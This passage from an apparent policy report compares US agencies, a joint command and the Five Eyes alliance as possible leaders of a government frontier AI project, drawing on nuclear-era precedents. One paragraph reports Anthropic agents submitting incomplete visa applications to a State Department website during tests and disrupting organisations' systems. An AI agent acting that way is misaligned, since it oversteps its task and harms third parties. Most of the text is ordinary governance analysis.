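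The director's office has a research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which is like a much smaller DARPA and also pays outsiders to do the research. The office has been shrinking, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced plans to cut its staff by more than 40%. Her successor, Jay Clayton, is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, so his experience is more relevant to supervising AI companies than to building models.

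On his ordinary powers, Clayton is the weakest of the three candidates. The case for taking him seriously rests on his second job.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

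The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and divided up its work. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, and CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describe these assignments:

| Official | Regular job | Task on the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chairs the Force; helps lead a group on carrying out the White House accord |
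| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director | Leads the accord group with Clayton |
| Emil Michael | Defense Department technology chief | Builds a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and other failures |
| Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office | Leads a committee on critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Leads a committee on law enforcement and responsibility |

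The members also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risk. It will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". According to Stan, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

Two days later Clayton told an interviewer that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat. He was considering whether to make companies report such incidents.

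The Force lacks both powers that would make it the leader of a government AI project. None of its assignments gives a member authority to start or stop a training run or involves getting a copy of a model. It also cannot punish a company itself. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing, according to CNA. The Justice Department then created its own task force on 5 November to work with him. Engadget quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche promising that "American innovators" would continue to power the technology's development.

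The Force's informal power is greater, because its members can recommend or threaten measures that other agencies would carry out. Michael's warning about export controls is an example. A company that expected such a measure might delay a release or change a model if Clayton asked. But the Force has so far used its influence to get information and repairs.

Its most recent known act was a meeting with the accord's signatories on 3 December, which followed the same pattern. Reuters reports that the companies set dates for auditors and board committees and promised internal controls to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

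The Force may not last long either. MeriTalk describes its 120 days as a deadline for sending recommendations to the president, but according to CNA's summary of the White House account, the group itself exists for 120 days. The 120 days, counted from the first meeting, end on 12 February 2027. Trump could extend the period, but so far he has not set up the Force to manage a programme that would take years.

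A coordinating committee can still lead to something larger, as Roosevelt's uranium committee did. If the Force recommended a national project, its members would have some say in who ran it. Michael would be better placed than Clayton, because he oversees DARPA and much of the Defense Department's other AI work. But Clayton told his interviewer that he wanted the government to stay informed without "holding people back", which doesn't require a government project.

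### Objections to control by a security agency

Many leading AI researchers in the United States cannot get security clearances because they are foreigners and, with rare exceptions, only American citizens can hold one. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. Some have since become American citizens, but investigators may still worry about their relatives abroad. Even an uncomplicated top-secret clearance can take more than half a year, which is a long time if AIR-10 is close.

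The Manhattan Project employed foreigners. Enrico Fermi was an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, while the United States was at war with Italy. But the project also let in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, who gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. An AI project could also make exceptions for foreigners, but it would take the same risk of espionage.

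This objection applies most strongly to work inside the NSA, where everyone needs a clearance. It also applies to a contractor if the whole contract is classified. The Defense Department has more room to adapt because it regularly pays for unclassified research by people without clearances. It could classify the final training run and the military uses while leaving earlier research open. This would work better if fewer people needed to see the weights.

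**Limits on domestic spying.** The NSA generally needs a court's approval before it targets an American's communications, and other rules restrict what it can keep about Americans. Frontier models are trained on huge amounts of text, much of it by or about Americans. The executive order that governs intelligence work already lets agencies collect publicly available information, so the rules would probably not stop the NSA from training on the open web. Training on private messages would be a much harder case, as would running an ordinary chatbot, because the NSA would receive whatever millions of Americans typed into it.

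A contract solves part of this problem, because the company can assemble the training data under its normal rules and deliver a finished model. But once an agency uses the model to search Americans' records, it makes little difference who trained it. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was partly about that kind of use.

Public distrust is a more serious problem for the NSA than for the rest of the Defense Department. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 revealed that the NSA had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress ended the programme two years later. In Gallup's polls, Americans have for years expressed far more confidence in the military than in Congress or large technology companies.

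Researchers may be the people whose trust matters most. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. Contracting the work to companies softens this objection, because a company can move unwilling employees to other projects, but the Maven protests show that it does not remove it. Opposition inside the companies also seems to have weakened, since four leading developers, including Google, had signed AI contracts with the Pentagon by July 2025, though nobody knows how many of their researchers would stay if the Pentagon decided what they trained.

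Secrecy can hide errors, and the government's review of frontier models already shows the problem. The White House finished the review framework by early August and has kept it confidential. Neither officials nor companies have to publish the results or say which companies took part, according to CBS News. De Mooy accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable, but warns that a process built on White House discretion could become permanent without public input. A secret training project would give outsiders even less chance of noticing a dangerous flaw.

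As a remedy, De Mooy also suggests that officials could publish the level of performance at which an AI system needs review while keeping the government's own tests secret, as they have long done under export rules for computers and encryption products. Defenders of a secret project could add that outsiders with security clearances and the intelligence committees in Congress can check what the public cannot, and that companies keep their training methods secret too.

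The phone-records programme is a reason to doubt that oversight by people with clearances would be enough. A secret court had approved it repeatedly and the intelligence committees knew about it, so people with clearances had been able to ask for years whether it worked. After the leak, an independent federal board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The same doubt applies to contractors, perhaps more strongly, because the company's trade secrets would add to the government's classified ones.

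No security agency is publicly known to have trained a frontier model. An agency would need time to learn how, and government pay would make it difficult to hire people who already know. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, while leading AI researchers can earn millions. Congress could allow higher pay, but an agency would still have to persuade whole teams to leave companies where they already have the chips and colleagues they need.

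This is a strong argument against an NSA or Defense Department laboratory building the first AIR-10 from scratch, but a weak one against a contract under which the company's own team would do the training. Leslie Groves relied on DuPont in the same way, but he also had experienced scientists to tell him whether the contractors were right. An agency in charge of an AI project would need similar advice to decide sensibly whether a training run was safe to continue, and most of the people qualified to give that advice now work for the companies the agency would be judging.

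## The Department of Energy and other civilian leaders

The Energy Department is the main rival to the security agencies because it already does secret scientific work on a large scale. Its laboratories design nuclear warheads and run the government's fastest known computers. Since November 2025 it has also run the Genesis Mission, but that programme mostly applies AI to science, and its budget is tiny compared with the likely cost of a frontier AI project.

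### How a national laboratory works

The Energy Department pays contractors to run sixteen of its seventeen national laboratories. It owns their buildings and equipment and usually the land, although a few stand on land leased from universities. A partnership that includes the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel runs Lawrence Livermore, and a subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia.

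The contractor employs the scientists, but federal officials keep an office at each site, approve the year's work, grade the contractor and can eventually replace it, so they could order a training run to start or stop. The government also normally gets unlimited rights to data that staff produce under the operating contract, which would probably include the weights of a model they trained. A frontier model built this way would almost automatically count as government-led.

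The laboratories' scientists are not civil servants, so the federal salary cap does not apply to them, though no laboratory pays what OpenAI does. The laboratories are barred from competing with private firms for ordinary business, so an AI company risks less by showing its methods to Livermore than to a rival. Under a cooperative research agreement, a company and a laboratory can both contribute staff and equipment, and the laboratory can keep the results confidential for up to five years.

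In 2025 OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, and installed them on Venado, a supercomputer used for classified work. The government had no say in how OpenAI trained o3, so this was a purchase with unusually tight security. Still, few other agencies are known to have held a leading company's weights on their own machines.

### Secrecy and the weapons laboratories

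The department grants its own security clearances. The higher of the two, Q, is roughly equivalent to top secret and gives access to nuclear weapons data. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia do much of their work in secured areas, while Lawrence Berkeley does no classified research and employs many foreigners. An AI project could therefore employ researchers without clearances at an open laboratory and carry out the final training run at a closed one.

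The department's security record is mixed. In 1999, fears that China had stolen warhead designs from Los Alamos led Congress to create the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at a Tennessee complex where the government stores uranium for weapons. In July 2025, hackers got into some of NNSA's systems through a flaw in Microsoft software. To protect model weights from China, the department would have to improve on this record, probably with the NSA's help.

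NNSA also complicates the question of who would be in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* calls it "semiautonomous". Its staff answer to the energy secretary through their own administrator, and officials elsewhere in the department cannot give them orders. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, is the under secretary for science, so he has no authority over the weapons laboratories. If a project used Oak Ridge's computers and Los Alamos's secure buildings, the secretary would have to settle any dispute between the two sides of the department.

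### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), relies on the president's general authority and cites no particular statute. All the work depends on money from Congress, and a later president could cancel the order.

The energy secretary is responsible for carrying out the mission within his department, while the president's science adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. The mission centres on a computing platform that combines laboratory supercomputers, commercial cloud services and federal scientific data. Researchers are supposed to use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The secretary had until August 2026 to try to show the platform working on at least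 one problem.

In February 2026 the department named 26 problems for Genesis to work on, including fusion energy, new materials and quantum computing. Seven of them focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. One is to combine sensor readings and intelligence to detect a nuclear attack, and another is to trace captured radioactive material to its source. Others involve searching old weapons-test records or helping warhead designers and factories work together faster. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who used to work at Livermore, thinks the department is a sensible choice to run such a programme because "it has labs, it has computers".

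In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia. A wider consortium has since grown to around 70 members, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Industry has pledged $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help.

The first large set of awards came on 22 July 2026. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. The largest will spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply.

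The Department of Energy made more awards on 8 October, to twelve larger "Phase II" projects and six smaller ones. These brought the first-year total to 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reports that, among the larger projects, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will simulate a fusion device and the particle physics laboratory Fermilab will try to cut the design time for specialised chips from months to minutes.

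### Whether Genesis is a frontier AI project

Officials often make Genesis sound like a government AI project. Carl Coe, the department's chief of staff, called it "on par with" the Manhattan Project and Apollo, MeriTalk reported in June 2026. The executive order also lists "large-scale model training" among the platform's uses.

The programme's goal is different, though. Genesis is meant to double American scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Coe thought five years might be enough. AIR-10 would make leading AI researchers ten times as fast, which is a much larger gain in a much narrower field. Genesis could succeed completely without producing AIR-10, for instance if hundreds of teams used models from OpenAI and Google to discover better magnets and enzymes.

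The ownership rules also fit a research programme better. Teams typically keep their inventions while the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. If one of the laboratories trains a specialised model, that right might be enough to say the government acquires it. But companies train their frontier models before bringing them to the platform, so officials do not decide when that training starts or stops. The government therefore leads parts of Genesis, but not the frontier AI in it.

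Genesis could still make a later frontier project easier to start. The department now has agreements with most of the leading developers, some experience managing them, and rules for letting outsiders use its computers. A president who wanted to start a national project quickly could reuse all of this, but would still need far more computing power.

### Laboratory computers and private data centres

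El Capitan, at Livermore, was the fastest publicly ranked supercomputer in the world when it entered full service in early 2025, but it is much smaller than the data centres where companies train frontier models.

| Machine or site | Operator | AI chips (approximate) | Power (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, California | Lawrence Livermore | 44,500 | 30 megawatts |
| Aurora, Illinois | Argonne | 63,700 | 39 megawatts |
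| Frontier, Tennessee | Oak Ridge | 37,900 | 25 megawatts |
| Colossus, Tennessee, in 2025 | xAI | 200,000 | 300 megawatts |
| Abilene, Texas, as planned for 2026 | OpenAI and partners | 400,000 | 1,200 megawatts |

The three government machines together use about 94 megawatts, less than a third of what Colossus needed in 2025 and about 8% of the power planned for Abilene. Power is probably a fairer comparison than chip counts, though a rough one, because the chips come from different makers and differ in speed.

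The gap is partly deliberate. The laboratories buy computers to simulate things like exploding warheads and the changing climate, which requires very precise arithmetic. AI training works well with less precise arithmetic, which is cheaper and faster. Many research groups also share each open machine, whereas a company can give most of a cluster to one training run for months. El Capitan mainly serves the weapons programme, which would have to give up much of its computing time for a frontier training run.

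The government also buys slowly. Livermore announced the contract for El Capitan in 2019, more than five years before the machine entered full service. xAI got the first 100,000 chips in Colossus running in about four months. Another large government cluster may not close the gap with companies if they build several more before it arrives.

More chips alone would not be enough. In 2023 researchers at Oak Ridge showed that they could set up training for a trillion-parameter model on about 3,000 of the Frontier supercomputer's chips, but they ran it only long enough to measure its speed. Argonne began work the same year on AuroraGPT, a family of language models for science, none of which has rivalled the leading AI companies' best models. Those companies have also spent years choosing training data and learning from millions of users. The laboratories' roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and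 technical staff know a great deal about physics and computing, but few have done that work.

In October 2025, Argonne, Nvidia and Oracle announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The department has also offered land at four of its sites for private data centres. This suggests a more practical way for it to lead, in which a company builds and runs the cluster on federal land and the department decides what to train.

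### Money and management

Very little of the department's 2026 budget of about $49 billion could go to AI, because about half of it goes to NNSA. Genesis fits best with the science offices. They received $8.26 billion, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. A frontier project would need six times that if it cost $50 billion a year.

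The administration's request for 2027 was modest. It sought $1.97 billion for AI across the department, more than double the year before, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Winners and Losers in the President's FY2027 Dept of Energy Budget Request*. About $1.2 billion would go to a new office to run Genesis. That money would support seven new supercomputers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*.

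Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion, FedScoop reports. A Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in three offices. House appropriators support the mission but want more detail about its costs and infrastructure, according to AGU (2026). Around 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, but that may include money they would have spent on similar research anyway. Gil told FedScoop that the programme was "limited by funding". He also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis. University scientists would have good reason to fear that a larger AI project would do the same.

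MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration sought $46 billion for "government-owned" AI infrastructure in the 2027 defence budget, 38 times what it wanted for the Genesis office. The money would buy far more computing than the Energy Department has. The military could use the computers only to run models it had bought, not to train frontier models. But the request is the best evidence so far of where this administration would put a large government AI project.

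The $46 billion was in the same $350 billion package as the administration's request for drones. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, has said Congress is "out of time" to pass the package, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. If the money never comes, the Energy Department will probably keep its lead in computing, but only over other agencies.

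The Department of Energy has not managed big construction projects well. In 2018 it abandoned a half-built plant in South Carolina for turning weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, after spending more than $5 billion. It also lost 3,050 federal employees in a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That count excludes the laboratories' scientists but includes people who write and supervise contracts, and an AI project run by private companies would need many such people.

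### Other ways to organise a civilian project

The Commerce Department's testing centre is the civilian body that works most closely on frontier models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, and now uses the initials CAISSI. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities. For example, they worked with the company Scale AI to develop 600 chemistry questions that could have harmless or harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

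CAISI is too small to lead a national project. Its yearly budget of $10 million would pay for less than two hours of a $50 billion programme. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that the centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days, and that the replacement resigned a few months later. The centre also stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its most plausible role is to advise whoever decides whether a training run is safe to continue. The Commerce Department as a whole is a stronger candidate because it has powers over exports and chip supply, but it has no experience running a large secret technical project.

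Congress could instead create a new agency, as it did for atomic energy in 1946. It could write the agency's mission around AI, let it pay competitive salaries and decide in advance who may stop a training run. But President Trump would have to sign the bill, and setting up the agency would take time. NASA opened about a year after Sputnik, and it inherited working laboratories. If the new Congress started in January 2027 and moved as fast, an AI agency might open in early 2028. It would still need computers, staff and secure buildings.

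**White House control** would be the quickest to arrange, because the president could keep the decisions for himself and his aides. He has already given his science adviser general leadership of Genesis. The Super Intelligence Force could help prepare for this, since its 120-day report is due to cover the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. But the White House has no laboratories or large programme budget, so a department would have to sign the contracts and manage the work. The president could decide when to train and deploy the most important models, but he could not make such decisions every day for years, so the department would probably end up making most of them.

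**A joint command** could combine the Pentagon's money with the Energy Department's laboratories. Operation Warp Speed shared the work between two departments, but the Navy's nuclear reactor programme is a closer model. From 1949 Hyman Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could request a reactor as a naval officer and approve the work as a commission official. The first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. An admiral still runs the programme for both the Navy and NNSA, serving an eight-year term.

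An AI director with two such posts could make most decisions about both training and deployment. It would be hard to say whether this was civilian or military leadership, although an admiral in the job would make it look military. The departments divide the work on nuclear warheads differently. The Pentagon says what it needs, NNSA designs and builds the warheads, and the armed forces take custody of them. An AI project on that model would leave training to the Energy Department and deployment to the Defense Department, and perhaps neither would have primary control.

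### How the US candidates compare

The table gives each candidate a score from 0 (almost nothing to offer) to 3 (strong). The scores are rough judgements of how well each candidate could run a frontier project, and a president might choose a weaker candidate for political reasons. Adding up the scores would be misleading because the criteria are not equally important. For example, a project can rent computers from a company, but it cannot do without money.

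The Energy Department scores higher than the Defense Department on staff and computing, and lower on mission, budget and contracts. If companies supplied the researchers and the data centres, most of the Energy Department's advantage would disappear. A joint command scores well because it combines the strengths of both departments, but this assumes that the two could agree on who was in charge.

| Candidate | Mission | Budget | Security | Staff | Computing | Contracts | Legal limits |
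|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 3: almost every branch could use the model | 3: about $1.1 trillion | 2: inspects most secret contractor sites, but has had leaks | 1: few people have trained frontier models | 1: five modest centres; $46 billion request not approved | 3: the government's largest buyer | 2: free to train a model, but limited in domestic use |
| NSA | 2: codes and cyber defence | 1: far too small without new money | 3: protects the most sensitive networks | 1: strong mathematicians, but everyone needs clearance | 1: secret, but known sites are small | 1: failed with Trailblazer | 1: strict rules on Americans' data |
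| Director of National Intelligence | 1: coordinates other agencies | 1: can move little money | 2: sets clearance standards | 0: small, shrinking office | 0: no known large machines | 1: small research agency | 1: department heads keep their authority |
| Energy Department | 2: science and warheads | 1: about $49 billion, mostly committed | 2: own clearance system, but serious past breaches | 2: many scientists, few with frontier experience | 2: best in government, far behind companies | 2: good laboratory model, poor record on large projects | 2: free to train a model, but weapons money is restricted |
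| Commerce Department, through CAISI | 1: tests and standards | 0: $10 million for the centre | 1: relies on the NSA for secret work | 1: skilled but very small team | 0: nothing suited to frontier training | 1: testing agreements only | 2: strong powers over exports and chips |
| New civilian agency | 3: Congress could design it for AI | 1: nothing until Congress acts | 1: would have to borrow a system | 2: could offer higher pay | 0: none at first | 1: would start without experienced buyers | 1: needs a new law |
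| White House | 2: the president can set priorities | 0: depends on departments' money | 2: can call on every agency | 0: few technical staff | 0: none of its own | 0: departments must do the buying | 2: can direct departments, but cannot spend without Congress |
| Joint defence and energy command | 3: military and scientific uses | 3: could use the defence budget | 2: experienced, with both departments' weaknesses | 2: laboratory scientists | 2: laboratory machines and military land | 3: defence buyers and laboratory agreements | 1: divided authority unless the president or Congress settles it |

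## The Five Eyes alliance as leader

Every candidate discussed so far answers to the US president. If Five Eyes led a project, American officials would have to share decisions on training and deployment with at least some of the other four governments. The five countries' intelligence agencies have trusted one another with secrets for decades. But the alliance has no known way of owning a frontier model, and its closest precedent, the atomic partnership of the Second World War, ended with the United States excluding its partners.

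### How the alliance works

During World War II, the US Army and Navy each built codebreaking ties with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. On 5 March 1946, boards of intelligence officials in London and Washington signed a peacetime agreement, now known as UKUSA. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time*.

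The agreement covers intelligence from foreign communications. Each side promised to share its intercepted messages, the codebooks and equipment it obtained, its broken codes and its translations. It could withhold a category of these only if the other side agreed, but it could withhold methods just by notifying the other that its special interests required it. A frontier model is more like a codebreaking method than an intercepted message, so under the 1946 terms the NSA could probably have kept one to itself. The documents that the two governments released in 2010 stop at 1956, so the rules may have changed since then. But NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) describes the agreement as still the foundation of the partnership.

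Each country takes part through its own signals-intelligence agency. Besides the NSA, these are Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Canada's Communications Security Establishment, the Australian Signals Directorate and New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau. Each has its own laws, ministers and budget, and none can give orders to another. The United States can also reduce the intelligence a member receives, as it did with New Zealand in 1985 after that country's government refused a visit by an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons.

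The agencies sometimes fund each other. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had given GCHQ at least £100 million over three years. Members can also make separate agreements for large joint projects. For example, the United States and Australia signed a treaty in 1966 to establish the satellite ground station at Pine Gap in central Australia. An American runs the station, with an Australian deputy.

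### What the alliance would need to run an AI project

| An AI project needs | What Five Eyes has | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to start and stop training | No known body that can give orders to all five agencies | A committee with voting rules |
| Money | Five national budgets and occasional payments between agencies, but no known joint budget | Agreed contributions from each country |
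| A way to hire an AI company | No known procurement arm | One member signs the contract for the others |
| An owner for the model weights | No known treaty organisation that can own property or sign contracts | A new treaty organisation, or a copy for each member |
| Rules for using the model | Each government decides on its own operations | A right for each member to block certain uses |

The quickest solution would be for one member to do the buying and owning, almost certainly the United States, because the leading developers are there. GCHQ could help pay and Australia could send staff, but if the NSA ordered the training runs and held the weights, the project would be American. To share the leadership, the other members would need rights they could enforce against the United States, such as a vote on each major training run.

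The Five Eyes members would find it hard to agree on voting rules. If any member could block a training run, New Zealand, with about five million people, could stop a project that the United States had mostly paid for. If the United States could overrule the other four members, it would lead the project itself.

If each Five Eyes member had a copy of the model's weights, it could deploy the model without the others' approval. The members could instead keep a single copy at a site where several governments had to approve its use, but in a serious dispute the country that controlled the site could probably ignore the others.

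### Tube Alloys and the Quebec Agreement

Britain was ahead of the United States when the two countries began working on an atomic bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of a rare form of uranium. A British committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade Vannevar Bush and President Roosevelt to speed up the American work. Britain then set up its own programme under the code name Tube Alloys.

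That October, Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that they coordinate the two efforts or even run them jointly. The British responded coolly because they were confident of their lead and worried about American security. But by July 1942 the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, was warning Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset". The US Army was taking over the American project, with money and factories that Britain could not match. In January 1943 the Americans restricted the exchange to information that Britain could use during the war, which excluded much of what it would need to build a bomb.

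Churchill pressed Roosevelt to restore the partnership, and on 19 August 1943 they signed the Quebec Agreement. It contained four main promises:

- neither country would use the bomb against the other;
- neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent;
- neither would give information about it to others without the other's consent;
- the American president would decide what commercial benefit Britain received after the war.

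The agreement also created the Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The committee was supposed to agree on each country's part in the work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes. It did not run the American project, which stayed under Leslie Groves and the Army. James Chadwick led the British scientists who joined American laboratories. About two dozen of them worked at Los Alamos, but the Americans kept the British scientists out of the plutonium plants.

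In 1944 the allies also created a joint buying organisation, the Combined Development Trust, to get control of uranium supplies, especially in the Belgian Congo. The United States paid half the cost. This is evidence that close allies can set up a procurement arm quickly. But both sides had something to offer, since Britain had influence with the Belgians and with the company that owned the Congolese mine.

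Britain used its right of consent once, on 4 July 1945, when its representatives on the committee agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. The bomb had not yet been tested, but the Americans had nearly finished it, and a British refusal would have been hard to imagine.

**The end of the partnership.** In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a second paper, which promised full collaboration after the war unless both countries agreed to end it. Roosevelt told almost nobody. After he died in April 1945, American officials could not find their copy and had to ask the British for one.

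The McMahon Act of 1946, which created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, also made it illegal to share most atomic information with other countries. Few members of Congress knew about the promises to Britain when they voted for it. Senior senators were furious when they learned in 1947 of the British right of consent. Britain gave up that right in January 1948, along with its claim to much of the Congolese uranium, in return for limited technical information. By then it had decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* notes that full cooperation returned only after Britain had shown it could make the weapon by itself. In 1958, the two countries signed the agreement that restored it.

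An ally's rights in a secret project therefore depended on two leaders and lasted only a few years after the project succeeded. A public treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to forget, although Congress could still override it in domestic law with a later statute. The British also had less to bargain with after the war, because the Americans had already learned most of what the British knew.

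In 1946 the United States signed the UKUSA intelligence-sharing agreement with Britain and, about five months later, passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear research. The intelligence partnership probably survived in part because the Americans still needed British listening posts and codebreakers. An ally in an AI project would be less likely to be shut out if it supplied something the United States needed continuously, such as electricity for the data centres, than if it contributed a good idea at the start.

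Britain kept what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos, and this helped it build a bomb. A copy of a model's weights would be worth far more to an ally than the scientists' knowledge was to Britain. If GCHQ had a copy on its own computers, it could keep using the model after the Americans ended the partnership, although it would not get the next version. An ally that feared being cut off, as Britain was in 1946, should therefore want a copy more than a seat on a committee. American officials know this history too, which gives them a reason to offer the seat instead.

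### What the alliance has done on AI

In November 2023, U.S. Representatives Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, introduced the Five AIs Act. DefenseScoop's *New legislation seeks to help Five Eyes alliance jointly accelerate artificial intelligence* quotes Gallagher saying that China must not be able to turn AI into a weapon.

US Congress' *H. R. 6425 (Five Eyes countries AI initiative)* (2023) would have directed the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary would have chosen a senior American defence official or military officer to lead it. The five countries would have compared their AI systems, tested systems on combined data and written a joint strategy for military and intelligence uses. They could also have bought some systems together, but the bill did not propose training a frontier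 model.

Each country would have kept control, under its own export laws, of any knowledge or technical data it produced. This would have protected an ally's contribution but given the ally no clear claim to the result. If Australia supplied intercepted messages and an American company used them to train a model in Texas, the Americans could say that the weights were their product. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* makes a similar point about secrets marked for Australian eyes only. The marking protects the secret but does not determine who controls a capability built from it.

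Neither the House bill nor a nearly identical Senate version, US Congress' *Five AIs Act 2024* (2024), became law, but a changed version passed in December 2024 as part of the annual defence policy act. US Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1087* replaces the Five Eyes countries with "allies and partners of the United States" and lets the Secretary of Defense decide which of them to invite. It drops the role for the Director of National Intelligence and covers only defence uses. The secretary can also give the job to an existing group. Whichever group does the work ends in September 2028 unless he extends it.

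The members' cyber agencies work together more closely, mainly on security advice. In April 2024, agencies from all five countries published guidance on deploying AI systems securely, including ways to protect model weights. A shared project could use this guidance, as could any company.

**The June 2026 warning.** On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) warned that frontier models would transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". It ends with the names of six cyber officials. Five work for the countries' signals-intelligence agencies, and the sixth was the acting director of CISA, the American civilian cyber agency. Some press reports credited the wrong body, including NDTV's *'The Timeline Is Months'*, which named the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, a group of watchdogs that review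 the intelligence agencies.

The officials told business leaders to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, restrict access and prepare for breaches. They did not propose a joint model or ask companies to hand anything over. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that the statement does not cite classified evidence for its timeline. The statement is therefore a sign of shared concern, but weak evidence that the alliance has secret knowledge of how fast AI will advance.

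Interior and security ministers from the five countries discussed AI again in Sydney in August. According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which features of a model might call for more government scrutiny and shared lessons from AI emergency exercises. The ministers were acting as customers and possible regulators, and the communiqué mentions no plan to build anything.

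Britain and Canada cooperate a little more closely with each other. In October they renewed a partnership between their AI testing institutes, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. They plan to send some sensitive information through Five Eyes channels, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The two governments use the alliance here to communicate securely but still decide separately what to do.

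### Early access to American models

In June 2026, several members learned that being able to use a model is different from controlling it. At the start of the month, Anthropic let organisations in more than 15 additional countries use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. The Financial Times reported that the expansion reached across Five Eyes, according to The Australia Today's *Australian organisations get access to Anthropic’s restricted AI model*. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reported that the Australian Signals Directorate welcomed the expansion.

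An export-control order issued on 12 June shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. It required the company to get a licence before giving its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Economist points out that the order made no exception for Five Eyes. The British government reportedly asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

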